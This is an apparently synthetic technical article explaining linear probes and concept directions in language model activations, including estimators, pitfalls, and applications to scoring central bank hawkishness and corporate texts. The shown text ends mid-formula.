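# Linear probing for concept directions in language models, from controlled tests to economic and institutional text

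## Activations, directions and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to a trained language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes when processing a text. The probe uses them to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, whether a review is favourable, or whether a central bank leans towards higher interest rates. The model stays frozen, meaning its weights don't change. The probe has one weight for each activation it reads, and together these weights define a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states. Researchers call this a concept direction and hope that texts containing more of the concept score higher along it. Most of the argument about probing concerns whether the direction really represents the concept it is named after.

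### From a sentence to a vector

A central bank might write, "Inflation remains elevated, and further rate increases may be appropriate." Economists would call this sentence hawkish, because it supports higher interest rates to hold down inflation. A dovish sentence supports lower rates.

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The Llama 3 models, which are openly downloadable, have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The 8-billion-parameter model replaces each token with a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers. At this point the vector for "rate" is the same whether the text is about interest rates or heart rates.

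The twelve vectors then pass through 32 layers, which add information from the context. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a way that probing researchers have widely adopted. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. One part of the layer, attention, moves information between tokens, so the vector at "rate" can include information from "Inflation" and "elevated". Another part works on each token separately. After any layer, a token's vector is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers so far have added.

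That vector, for one token at one layer, is called an activation or hidden state. The example sentence has 12 tokens and the model has 32 layers, which gives 384 activations, or about 1.6 million numbers. A probe usually takes just one vector per text at each layer, and reducing the token vectors to one is called pooling. In models of this type, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The last token is therefore a natural choice, since only its activation can draw on the whole sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use the activation at the full stop to represent a whole sentence for a similar reason. Other researchers average over all tokens, or take the largest value across tokens in each of the vector's 4,096 positions.

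### Directions, scores and probes

A concept direction is a vector $d$ with the same number of entries as the activation $h$. A text's score is the dot product of $d$ and $h$, found by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results.

$$s = d \cdot h = d_1h_1 + d_2h_2 + \dots + d_nh_n$$

Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of 4,096, and the hawkish direction were (0.6, 0, 0.8). A text with activation (2, 5, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and one with activation (−1, 5, 0.5) would score −0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.2. The middle number does not affect the score because the direction has a zero there. The first text lies further along the direction than the second, but the scores have no natural unit, so a score of 2.0 does not mean "twice as hawkish" as a score of 1.0.

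A probe that classifies also needs a threshold. In the usual notation, it computes $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ holds the weights and $b$, the bias, shifts the threshold. It labels a text hawkish if the result is above zero. If $w$ is the direction above and $b$ is −1, the two texts score 1.0 and −1.2, so the probe labels only the first hawkish. Logistic regression, a common choice, converts these scores into probabilities, here about 0.73 and 0.23. The threshold is a flat surface in activation space, at right angles to the weight vector.

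Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, averaged the activations of each text into 2,048 numbers per layer, then fitted a probe with 2,048 weights and one bias to separate sentences about, for example, harm from matched neutral ones. Dividing the weight vector by its length gave the concept direction. Another common way to get such a direction is to subtract the average activation of one group of texts from that of another.

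### Judging a probe

Reblitz-Richardson fitted those 2,049 parameters to 64 texts. With so many more weights than examples, a flat surface can nearly always separate the training texts, whatever their labels, so success on them means very little. Researchers therefore test a probe on held-out data, which are texts not used to fit it.

A careful study holds out two sets of examples. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) used 2,000 sentences from company reports and news for each of three topics (environmental, social and governance). For one of its methods, it used 1,000 sentences to find the directions, 500 to choose settings such as the threshold, and 500 for the final test. Choosing the threshold on the test sentences instead would have raised accuracy by 0.013 on average, only because the threshold would have been fitted to the same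 labels used to score it.

Accuracy is the share of texts that the probe labels correctly, and it depends on the threshold. AUROC, called AUC in some papers, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two hawkish texts score 2.0 and 0.4, and two dovish texts score 0.9 and −0.2. The hawkish text scores higher in three of the four hawkish–dovish pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. With a threshold of 1, accuracy is also 0.75. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers accuracy to 0.5 but leaves AUROC unchanged.

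AUROC and accuracy can differ widely. Hazenoot and colleagues also asked each model directly whether a sentence concerned the environment, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model ranked the sentences almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.969 and 0.973, but their accuracies were 0.864 and 0.930. The smaller model was probably less accurate because equal probabilities of "yes" and "no" were the wrong cutoff for it.

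Transfer is how well a probe performs on a dataset, task or domain other than the one it was trained on. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to see whether the output changes.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual explanation for why a weighted sum of activations could recover a concept like hawkishness is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give as examples whether a text is in French or English, and whether the person in it is male or female.

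Zhang and McCoy write the activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present in the text, $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$. The dot product with $d$ is then $d \cdot c_1 + d \cdot c_2 + \dots + d \cdot c_n$. If $d$ is at right angles to every concept vector except the hawkish one, the score depends on hawkishness alone; otherwise, other concepts affect it too. The architecture gives this picture some support, since each layer of a transformer reads the residual stream through a linear operation, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that this may push training towards linear representations. However, the sum does not record order. Zhang and McCoy point out that the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 contain the same numbers and would get the same vector.

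The linear representation hypothesis remains a hypothesis, and researchers use the name for several different claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is "not one hypothesis but a family". Park and colleagues separate three meanings: that pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" all differ along the same line, that a linear probe can predict the concept, and that adding a vector changes the concept in the output without disturbing other concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) instead separates two claims, both of which a probe relies on: that a model stores features linearly, and that a linear readout can recover them.

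*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The evidence so far is against the strong version. Some models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers for addition along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls a strong form of the hypothesis "almost certainly false". The weak version is consistent with these cases, but it is hard to refute because it doesn't specify which features are directions.

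Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one location inside it, one feature and one set of texts. Their best example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers instead labelled each stone as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%, although only the definition of the feature had changed. So researchers cannot assume that a model represents "hawkish", as economists define it, along a line.

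### Where the method came from

The idea of meaningful directions became popular with word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so the step from the male word to the female word is about the same in both pairs. This pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues recount that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one.

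Classifiers trained on internal vectors came soon afterwards. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical survey of the method, traces them to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a study of image recognition, helped establish the word "probe". Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer of a network and compared the classifiers to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting what they measure. In one 50-layer network, the probes' error on new images fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output.

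The probes kept improving with depth even though no layer can add information about the picture that was not already in the pixels. Alain and Bengio concluded that a network works by rearranging information into a convenient form. A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use that information, not how much of it is present.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, studied the direction itself. A user defines a concept by collecting examples, perhaps 30 pictures of striped things, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of random pictures. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the "concept activation vector". Kim and colleagues then measured whether moving an image's activation along the striped vector made the network more likely to classify the image as a zebra. Because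 a random set of pictures also yields a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times against different random pictures, and kept only concepts whose effect was consistent.

Language models have since become the main subject. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) lists reports of linear directions for sentiment, truthfulness, humour, political ideology, time and place.

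Concept directions gave economists and political scientists another way to turn text into variables. They had long done this by counting words from a dictionary or training classifiers on hand-labelled sentences, and more recently by asking a language model for a rating. In *LLM-Measure*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2024) proposed projecting activations onto a concept direction instead, with the Federal Reserve's policy stance as one of their cases. This gives a continuous score that can be used directly in a regression. The method needs only an open model, so anyone with the same model and prompts can recompute the score.

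The projected scores also changed less when the instructions were reworded. In a test on hotel reviews, Yang and colleagues rephrased their definition of information overload. The model's direct ratings before and after the change correlated at 0.539, compared with 0.958 for the projected scores. This stability is useful, but a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Using activations instead of ratings also does not remove the problem of disagreement between models, and freezing one model does not establish what scores another would give. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which studies language models as measuring instruments on 1,946 earnings calls by large American companies, treats such disagreement as a measurement fault to be diagnosed.

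### Four claims

A study that presents a hawkishness probe may be claiming any of four things, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

The most modest claim about a probed concept is that it is readable, meaning that a linear rule can recover its label from the activations of held-out texts similar to the training texts. Good accuracy on these held-out texts is enough to establish this.

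A study may make the more ambitious claim that a probe detects more than wording. Hawkish statements probably use words like "inflation" and "tightening" more often than dovish ones, so a probe could score well by picking up vocabulary alone. Wang, Pérez and colleagues raise this doubt about models that measure uncertainty in financial texts in *Localization and Steering of Economic Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. The basic check is a lexical baseline, a classifier that uses only word or character counts. A stricter check uses texts whose meaning differs from what their vocabulary suggests.

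Another claim is that the direction still tracks the concept in new text. A probe fitted to Federal Reserve minutes might fail on speeches, on another central bank's documents, or on text from a decade when the main concerns were different. For building an index, accuracy on new text matters at least as much as accuracy on the original collection.

Finally, a study may claim that the model uses the direction to produce its output. Belinkov stresses that probing alone cannot show this, because the researcher trains the probe separately and then ignores the model's own task. Anyone who wants to explain or control the model needs this claim, though an economist who only wants a reliable score does not. To support it, a researcher has to change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected for that concept.

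## How a concept direction is computed

Researchers follow much the same steps to compute a direction for any concept. They collect labelled texts, often put a fixed prompt around each one, run the frozen model on them, and keep one activation per text from one layer. They then fit a direction on some of the texts, choose a threshold on others, and test the result on the rest. The choices made before fitting can matter as much as the fitting itself.

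### Texts and labels

Sometimes the labels already exist, as with product reviews that have star ratings. Otherwise the researcher has to write or select texts with and without the concept. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that evoke a concept with prompts on closely related matters that leave it out. The two texts in a contrast pair are matched even more closely, differing in the concept and in as little else as possible, as in "The committee sees a case for raising rates" and "The committee sees a case for cutting rates". Any other difference between the two groups can end up in the direction. If all the hawkish texts date from 2022 and all the dovish ones from 2020, a probe might detect mentions of the pandemic instead.

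Another approach is to vary an instruction rather than the text. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, took 400 general statements such as "Life is what you make of it" and asked the model for its thoughts on each. For half of them, they first told the model to play someone who is afraid of marriage. Researchers usually label a prompt 1 if it includes the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. They argue that this is too coarse, because telling a model to play someone afraid of snakes should change its answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than its answer to "What color is the sky?" They therefore replaced the 1 with a measure of the model's attention to the instruction. Directions computed this way suit steering but are a less obvious choice for measuring text, because they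 track what the researcher told the model to do.

### Framing prompts

A framing prompt is fixed wording that the researcher puts around each text, often naming or defining the concept. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) used "Which political party supports the following position?" for political leaning and a request for a rating out of 5 for product reviews. The prompt specifies which property of the text matters, so information about that property is more likely to reach the last token, where most probes read it.

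A language model computes its next token from the activation at the last token. If the prompt asks whether a sentence is hawkish, that activation has to contain whatever the model needs to begin its answer. A probe trained at that position may therefore learn to tell "about to answer hawkish" from "about to answer dovish". Such a probe will do well wherever the model would have answered well, and it will tend to repeat the model's mistakes. Its score may still be useful, but it is mostly an indirect way of getting the model's answer. It also doesn't show that the model represents hawkishness when it processes a central bank statement without such a question.

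In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) computed a direction for "unknown" as the difference in mean activations between general-knowledge questions for which none of a model's six answers was correct and questions for which at least one was. They read the activations before the model began to answer. The models often replied that they did not know, and these refusals made up 68 to 92% of the first group. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the mean difference mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly.

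The problem is worse when the prompt differs between the classes. To find a direction for honesty, Beaglehole and colleagues told the model to pretend to be either an honest or an untruthful person making statements about the world. A probe can separate the two classes by detecting which adjective appeared earlier in the prompt.

A researcher can check what a probe detects by putting the text before the question and reading the activations at the text's own tokens. These activations cannot depend on the question, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The researcher can also change the form of the answer, for instance by having "A" mean hawkish in half the prompts and dovish in the other half. A direction that tracks the coming letter will fail when the letters' meanings switch.

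The probe can also be compared with the model's own answers on the same texts. On HaluEval, a collection of correct and invented answers, Beaglehole and colleagues detected the invented ones with 93.8% accuracy from the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Asking the same model directly gave 60.0% accuracy. This suggests that the activations contain information beyond the answer the model is about to give, but the comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples and had a threshold fitted to them. Comparing AUROC would be fairer.

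### Layer and token

Running the model once gives the activations at every layer, so researchers often fit a probe at each layer and keep the one that does best on held-out validation texts. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, instead computed for each layer the ratio of the distance between true and false statements to the spread within each group. This ratio peaked at layer 12 (counting from zero) for Llama-3.1-8B, but for the older Llama-2-7B it peaked only for statements about Spanish–English translation. If the ratio stays flat across layers, there may be no single direction to find.

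The exact layer may not matter much. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer in advance, a little under halfway through each of three models. When they later tried ten depths, the best layer improved average AUROC by at most 0.004.

The choice of token can matter far more. Every prompt in Davarmanesh and colleagues' study ended with the same four tokens marking the start of the model's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. None of these tokens is related to the concept. For concepts such as fear of marriage, mean differences computed at the opening marker steered the model successfully 72.5% of the time, compared with only 6 to 7% for the other three tokens. For moods, the opening marker was the worst of the four. Reading a concept may be less sensitive to the choice of token than steering is, but "the last token" is still not a precise enough description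 of a method.

*White Bear* averages over all tokens because this makes the result depend less on how a prompt ends. Taking the maximum seems to work less well. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token separated the classes better than the maximum did for both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models.

### Splitting and standardising

Before fitting anything, the researcher divides the texts into training, validation and test sets. Related texts, such as the two members of a contrast pair or all the sentences of one speech, have to stay in the same set. If a speech is split between the training and test sets, a probe can do well by recognising the speech rather than the concept.

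Many researchers then standardise the activations by subtracting the average of each of the 4,096 numbers and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Both must be calculated from the training texts only, or information about the test texts leaks into the fitting. Standardising makes settings easier to compare between models whose activations differ in scale. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, a typical activation vector had a length of about 10 in the Llama model and about 40,000 in the Gemma model.

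### The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant

The simplest direction is the mean difference. If $\mu_1$ is the average activation of texts with the concept and $\mu_0$ the average of texts without it, then

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

This ignores how much the activations vary within each class. It is the best linear direction if they vary equally in every direction, which is rarely true of language models. The Fisher discriminant corrects for the variation:

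$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies among texts of the same class and how each pair of numbers varies together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to noisy numbers. The resulting direction maximizes the gap between the class averages relative to the spread within classes. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUROC.

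Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Hawkish texts average (1, 1) and dovish texts (−1, −1). Within each class, the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated and normally distributed.

The mean difference is (2, 2), which is the same direction as (1, 1), so a text's score is the sum of its two numbers. The average scores of the two classes are 2 and −2, a gap of 4. The variance of the scores within each class is 9 + 1 = 10, so the standard deviation is 3.16 and the gap is 1.26 standard deviations. For normal distributions, AUROC is $\Phi(\text{gap}/\sqrt{2})$, where the gap is in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. This gives 0.81.

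The Fisher discriminant divides each entry of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance, giving (2/9, 2), the same direction as (1, 9). Using (1, 9), the class averages are now 10 and −10, and the variance within each class is 9 + 81 × 1 = 90. The gap between the averages is therefore 20/9.49, or 2.11 standard deviations, and the AUROC is 0.93.

With real activations, this calculation runs into trouble. The covariance matrix of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer texts than numbers it has no inverse. Researchers therefore add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal:

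$$w_\lambda = (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and the direction is the mean difference. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the direction approaches the Fisher discriminant, provided the covariance matrix has an inverse. A natural middle value is the average within-class variance, which is 5 in the example.

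| Direction in the example | Weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First number alone | (1, 0) | 0.68 |
| Mean difference | (1, 1) | 0.81 |
| Regularised, $\lambda = 5$ | (3, 7) | 0.89 |
| Second number alone | (0, 1) | 0.92 |
| Fisher discriminant | (1, 9) | 0.93 |

The mean difference does worse than the second number alone, because it gives the noisy first number equal weight. Something similar happens in real models. Sadeghi and Becker computed 13 directions between the two extremes, plus the mean difference itself, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all six cases, the best probe had a $\lambda$ close to the average within-class variance and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference.

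Standardising the activations before taking the mean difference can change the direction. In the example, doing this and then converting the weights back to the original units gives the direction (1, 5) and raises AUROC from 0.81 to 0.93. Two papers that both report a "mean difference" may therefore have used quite different directions.

### Weights and patterns

In the example, hawkish and dovish texts differ by the same amount in both numbers, but the Fisher discriminant gives the second number nine times the weight of the first. Anyone who assumed that the weights show how much the texts differ in each number would wrongly conclude that they differ almost entirely in the second.

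Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, raised this problem for brain imaging, where a classifier's weights can be mistaken for a map of brain activity. The weights are a filter, which extracts a signal from the data. The pattern is how the data change when the signal changes. For a linear probe, the pattern is the covariance matrix multiplied by the weights. In the example, this gives (9 × 1, 1 × 9) = (9, 9), which has the same direction as the mean difference. This works in general because multiplying by $\Sigma_W$ undoes the $\Sigma_W^{-1}$ in the Fisher formula. Sadeghi and Becker show that the covariance of all texts, without separating the classes, also gives the direction of the mean difference, here as (19, 19).

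A probe can put a large weight on a number that has nothing to do with the concept. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, gives a simple example that also applies to activations. Suppose one number equals hawkishness minus sentence length, and another equals sentence length. Their sum is exactly hawkishness, so the best probe weights them equally. But the second number only cancels noise in the first. If sentence length is unrelated to hawkishness, the pattern's second entry is zero.

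Whether weights or patterns are more useful depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues mention a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who needs to know where a function originates. Someone decoding brain signals to operate a device needs the most accurate reading, wherever it comes from. An economist scoring central bank statements also needs an accurate reading and should usually prefer the weights. A researcher who claims to have found how a model represents hawkishness needs the pattern.

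The two directions also have different effects when removed from the activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) proves that removing the pattern eliminates all the information about the concept that a linear probe could use, whereas removing the filter leaves some. In the two-number example, removing the Fisher direction leaves a score with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.5, the level of guessing, after removing the mean difference.

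Patterns are also more stable than weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each of its probes five times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and compared the two least similar versions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The median cosine was 0.82 for the weights in a Llama model and 0.84 in a Qwen model, against 0.99 for both the patterns and the mean differences. So a probe's weights depend noticeably on which texts are in the training set, even when the difference between the classes does not. This is a good reason to report the mean difference alongside the probe, whichever steers better.

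### Ridge and logistic regression

Ridge regression chooses the weights $w$ and bias $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of text $i$ and $h_i$ its activation. The first term measures the prediction errors and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, a probe with more weights than texts could usually fit the training labels perfectly in infinitely many ways. With labels of 0 and 1, ridge regression gives exactly the direction $w_\lambda$ from the regularised family above. Its advantage is that the label can be any number, such as a star rating or next year's inflation rate, whereas the mean difference needs two groups. It assumes that the label rises in a straight line along the direction.

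Logistic regression predicts a probability instead, $p_i = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)})$, and minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds are linear in the activation. For normally distributed classes with the same covariance, it finds the Fisher direction if there is enough data, but there usually isn't. When a hyperplane perfectly separates the two classes of training texts, the direction depends heavily on the regularization penalty. As the penalty shrinks, the direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That direction depends only on the few texts nearest the boundary, which may help explain why probe weights are unstable.

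### Directions from pairs

With contrast pairs, a researcher can subtract one activation in each pair from the other, giving differences $\delta_i = h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$, and look for the direction in which these differences are largest overall. This is their first principal component:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(v \cdot \delta_i)^2.$$

The method assumes that the concept is the largest source of variation in the differences. This is reasonable for well-matched pairs, because subtraction removes whatever the two texts share. If the pairs in the two-number example shared all their noise, every difference would be (2, 2) and the method would return the mean difference. But if the researcher pairs hawkish and dovish texts at random, noise in the first number becomes the largest source of variation. The direction is then roughly (1, 0.24), and AUROC falls to 0.72, lower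 than with the mean difference. On HaluEval, Beaglehole and colleagues measured an accuracy of 77.3% for a version of this method, compared with 92.0% for ridge and 92.8% for logistic regression at the best layer.

The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, since $v$ and $-v$ fit equally well. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) chooses the sign that makes scores correlate positively with the labels, which is a common solution.

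Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, does without labels during fitting. As Bao and colleagues note, it is a method for yes/no questions. The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so that exactly one version is true. Subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and likewise for "No", removes the constant effect of the two words. The method then fits a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$, by minimising the average over all pairs of

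$$\big[\,p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\,\big]^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. The second term keeps the probe from always answering 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

However, the formula isn't specific to truth. Any property that one version of each pair has and the other lacks would satisfy it equally well, so the method relies on truth being the easiest such property to find. The method also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Replacing each probability $p$ with $1 - p$ doesn't change the loss for a pair whose probabilities sum to 1, so the researcher still needs a few labels or some other way to choose.

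### The Recursive Feature Machine

The Recursive Feature Machine starts with a nonlinear predictor and then extracts directions from it. *Science* published the study that applied this method to concept directions in February 2026, and *Aggregate and conquer* is an early version of that study. The team applied the method to 512 concepts, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. For a concept such as "conspiracy theorist", they would train it on 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones.

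The method repeats two steps. In the first, it fits a kernel ridge regression, which predicts a text's label from its similarity to each training text:

$$f(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,K_M(h, h_i), \qquad K_M(h, h') = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(h-h')^{\top} M\,(h-h')}\Big).$$

The fit determines the coefficients $\alpha_i$, and $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The matrix $M$ determines how much a difference in each direction counts towards that distance. At the start, all directions count equally.

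The second step updates $M$. At each training text, the gradient $\nabla f$ is the vector that shows how the prediction would change if each number in the activation rose slightly. Multiplying every gradient by itself as an outer product, which gives a matrix, and averaging the results gives the average gradient outer product:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}.$$

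Directions that strongly affect the prediction count for more in the next round. Beaglehole and colleagues ran eight rounds at each layer, then took the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction along which the prediction is most sensitive on average. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), which introduced the method, explains why it uses $M$. In trained neural networks, $M$ closely matches a matrix computed from the weights of each layer, so $M$ seems to capture which features of the input a network has learned to use.

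If $f$ is linear, its gradient is the same weight vector everywhere, and the top eigenvector is that vector. The method therefore differs from a linear probe only when the concept is nonlinear. Suppose a researcher wants to detect extreme statements, whether hawkish or dovish, and the first number in the activation measures hawkishness. Extreme statements lie at both ends of this scale, so their average may be the same as for moderate ones, and the mean difference would then be zero. A nonlinear predictor could learn $f(h) = h_1^2$. Its gradient is $(2h_1, 0)$, so the top eigenvector is $(1, 0)$, the direction that measures hawkishness.

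But the score along that direction is high for hawkish statements and low for dovish ones, so it still doesn't measure extremeness. The researcher needs a second nonlinear step to use the direction for that. Beaglehole and colleagues often kept two or more eigenvectors and trained another predictor on the scores.

The Recursive Feature Machine's extra complexity doesn't always help. With the best single layer on HaluEval, it reached 91.6%, slightly below both ridge and logistic regression. But when directions learned from question answering were reused to detect hallucinations more generally, it reached 82.0%, compared with 78.6% for ridge and 71.0% for logistic regression. Hazenoot and colleagues have also compared it with simpler probes on their company sentences.

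### Combining layers

Instead of choosing one layer, a researcher can fit a probe at every layer and train a second predictor on all the scores. This is called stacking. For a 32-layer model with one direction per layer, the second predictor receives only 32 numbers per text:

$$z = (d_1 \cdot h_1,\; d_2 \cdot h_2,\; \dots,\; d_{32} \cdot h_{32}).$$

Beaglehole and colleagues trained the second predictor on validation texts. Reusing the training texts would favour the layers that had memorised them best. Stacking raised their highest accuracy from 92.8% to 93.8% on HaluEval, and from 82.0% to 84.6% on general hallucinations. On a harder task with six categories and only 50 test texts per split, the best single layer scored 70.2% and stacking scored 66.7%, though results varied by more than this difference between splits.

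If the second predictor is linear, the stacked score is still a weighted sum, but of 131,072 activations from 32 layers, so it no longer corresponds to a direction in any single layer. This doesn't matter if the goal is only a good score, but it makes it harder to support claims about where the model represents the concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods above all start from a concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from a large collection of activations and looks for directions that help describe them. It approximates each activation as $h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots$, where the directions $d_i$ form a fixed dictionary with many more entries than the activation has numbers, and only a few of the strengths $f_i$ are above zero for any one token. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, put the training data for one widely used set at about a billion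 activations. Researchers interpret the directions after training, usually by collecting the tokens on which each is strongest and asking a language model for a label. Someone studying monetary policy would then search these labels for something like "hawkish". The dictionary might contain a good match, several partial ones or none, and a plausible label does not guarantee that the direction tracks hawkishness as economists define it.

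### The threshold and the final test

A probe used for classification also needs a threshold. If both classes are equally common and equally spread out, the best threshold is halfway between their average scores, which is zero in the two-number example. In practice, researchers try several values on the validation texts. The threshold depends on how common the concept is. If half the training sentences are hawkish but only a tenth of sentences in real speeches are, the threshold should be higher, though the direction can stay the same.

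Researchers should evaluate on the test texts only once, after making every other decision. Combining 32 layers, three pooling methods, five estimators and seven penalties gives 3,360 probes, and part of the best probe's score on any set of texts will be due to luck.

A probe could score well on a test because of the fitting procedure rather than anything the model learned. Bao and colleagues checked this by replacing all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and training the same four kinds of probe on true and false statements about animals. AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. The real model's result therefore depended on what it had learned in training, although the check does not establish which property of the statements the probes were detecting.

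## What theory says a successful probe shows

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labels on a small set of texts. The reason is easier to see in two dimensions, where a straight line can split three points into two groups in every possible way, provided the points don't all lie on one line. With four points, some labelings can't be separated. For example, if the points form a square and opposite corners share a label, no straight line separates the labels.

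In $d$ dimensions, a linear probe can fit every possible labelling of at most $d+1$ points in general position (with no special alignment, such as three in a row). A probe has $d$ weights and one bias, so requiring it to output exactly +1 or −1 for each of $d+1$ texts gives $d+1$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns, which have a solution for any choice of labels. With activations of 4,096 numbers, the limit is 4,097 texts, so a researcher could label 1,000 central bank sentences by tossing a coin and still find a probe that reproduces every label. Even with 8,194 sentences, twice the limit, probes can reproduce exactly half of all possible labellings.

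A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss would be right about half the time on new sentences. For this reason, only held-out results count, and researchers also use control tasks to measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. Good held-out accuracy shows that the label can be read from the activations, but not that the model learned to encode it there.

### Random features

A network that has learned nothing can also support an accurate probe. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* using random features, which are nonlinear functions of the input with randomly chosen parameters, such as the cosine of a random weighted sum. One such feature carries little information about hawkishness. But a linear probe computes a weighted sum of features, and with enough random features that sum can approximate any sufficiently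 smooth function of the input, much as a sum of sine waves can approximate a curve.

Suppose a researcher wants to recover $k$ quantities with a total mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$. A good linear readout exists with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of random features is at least

$$d = \frac{k\,K^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta},$$

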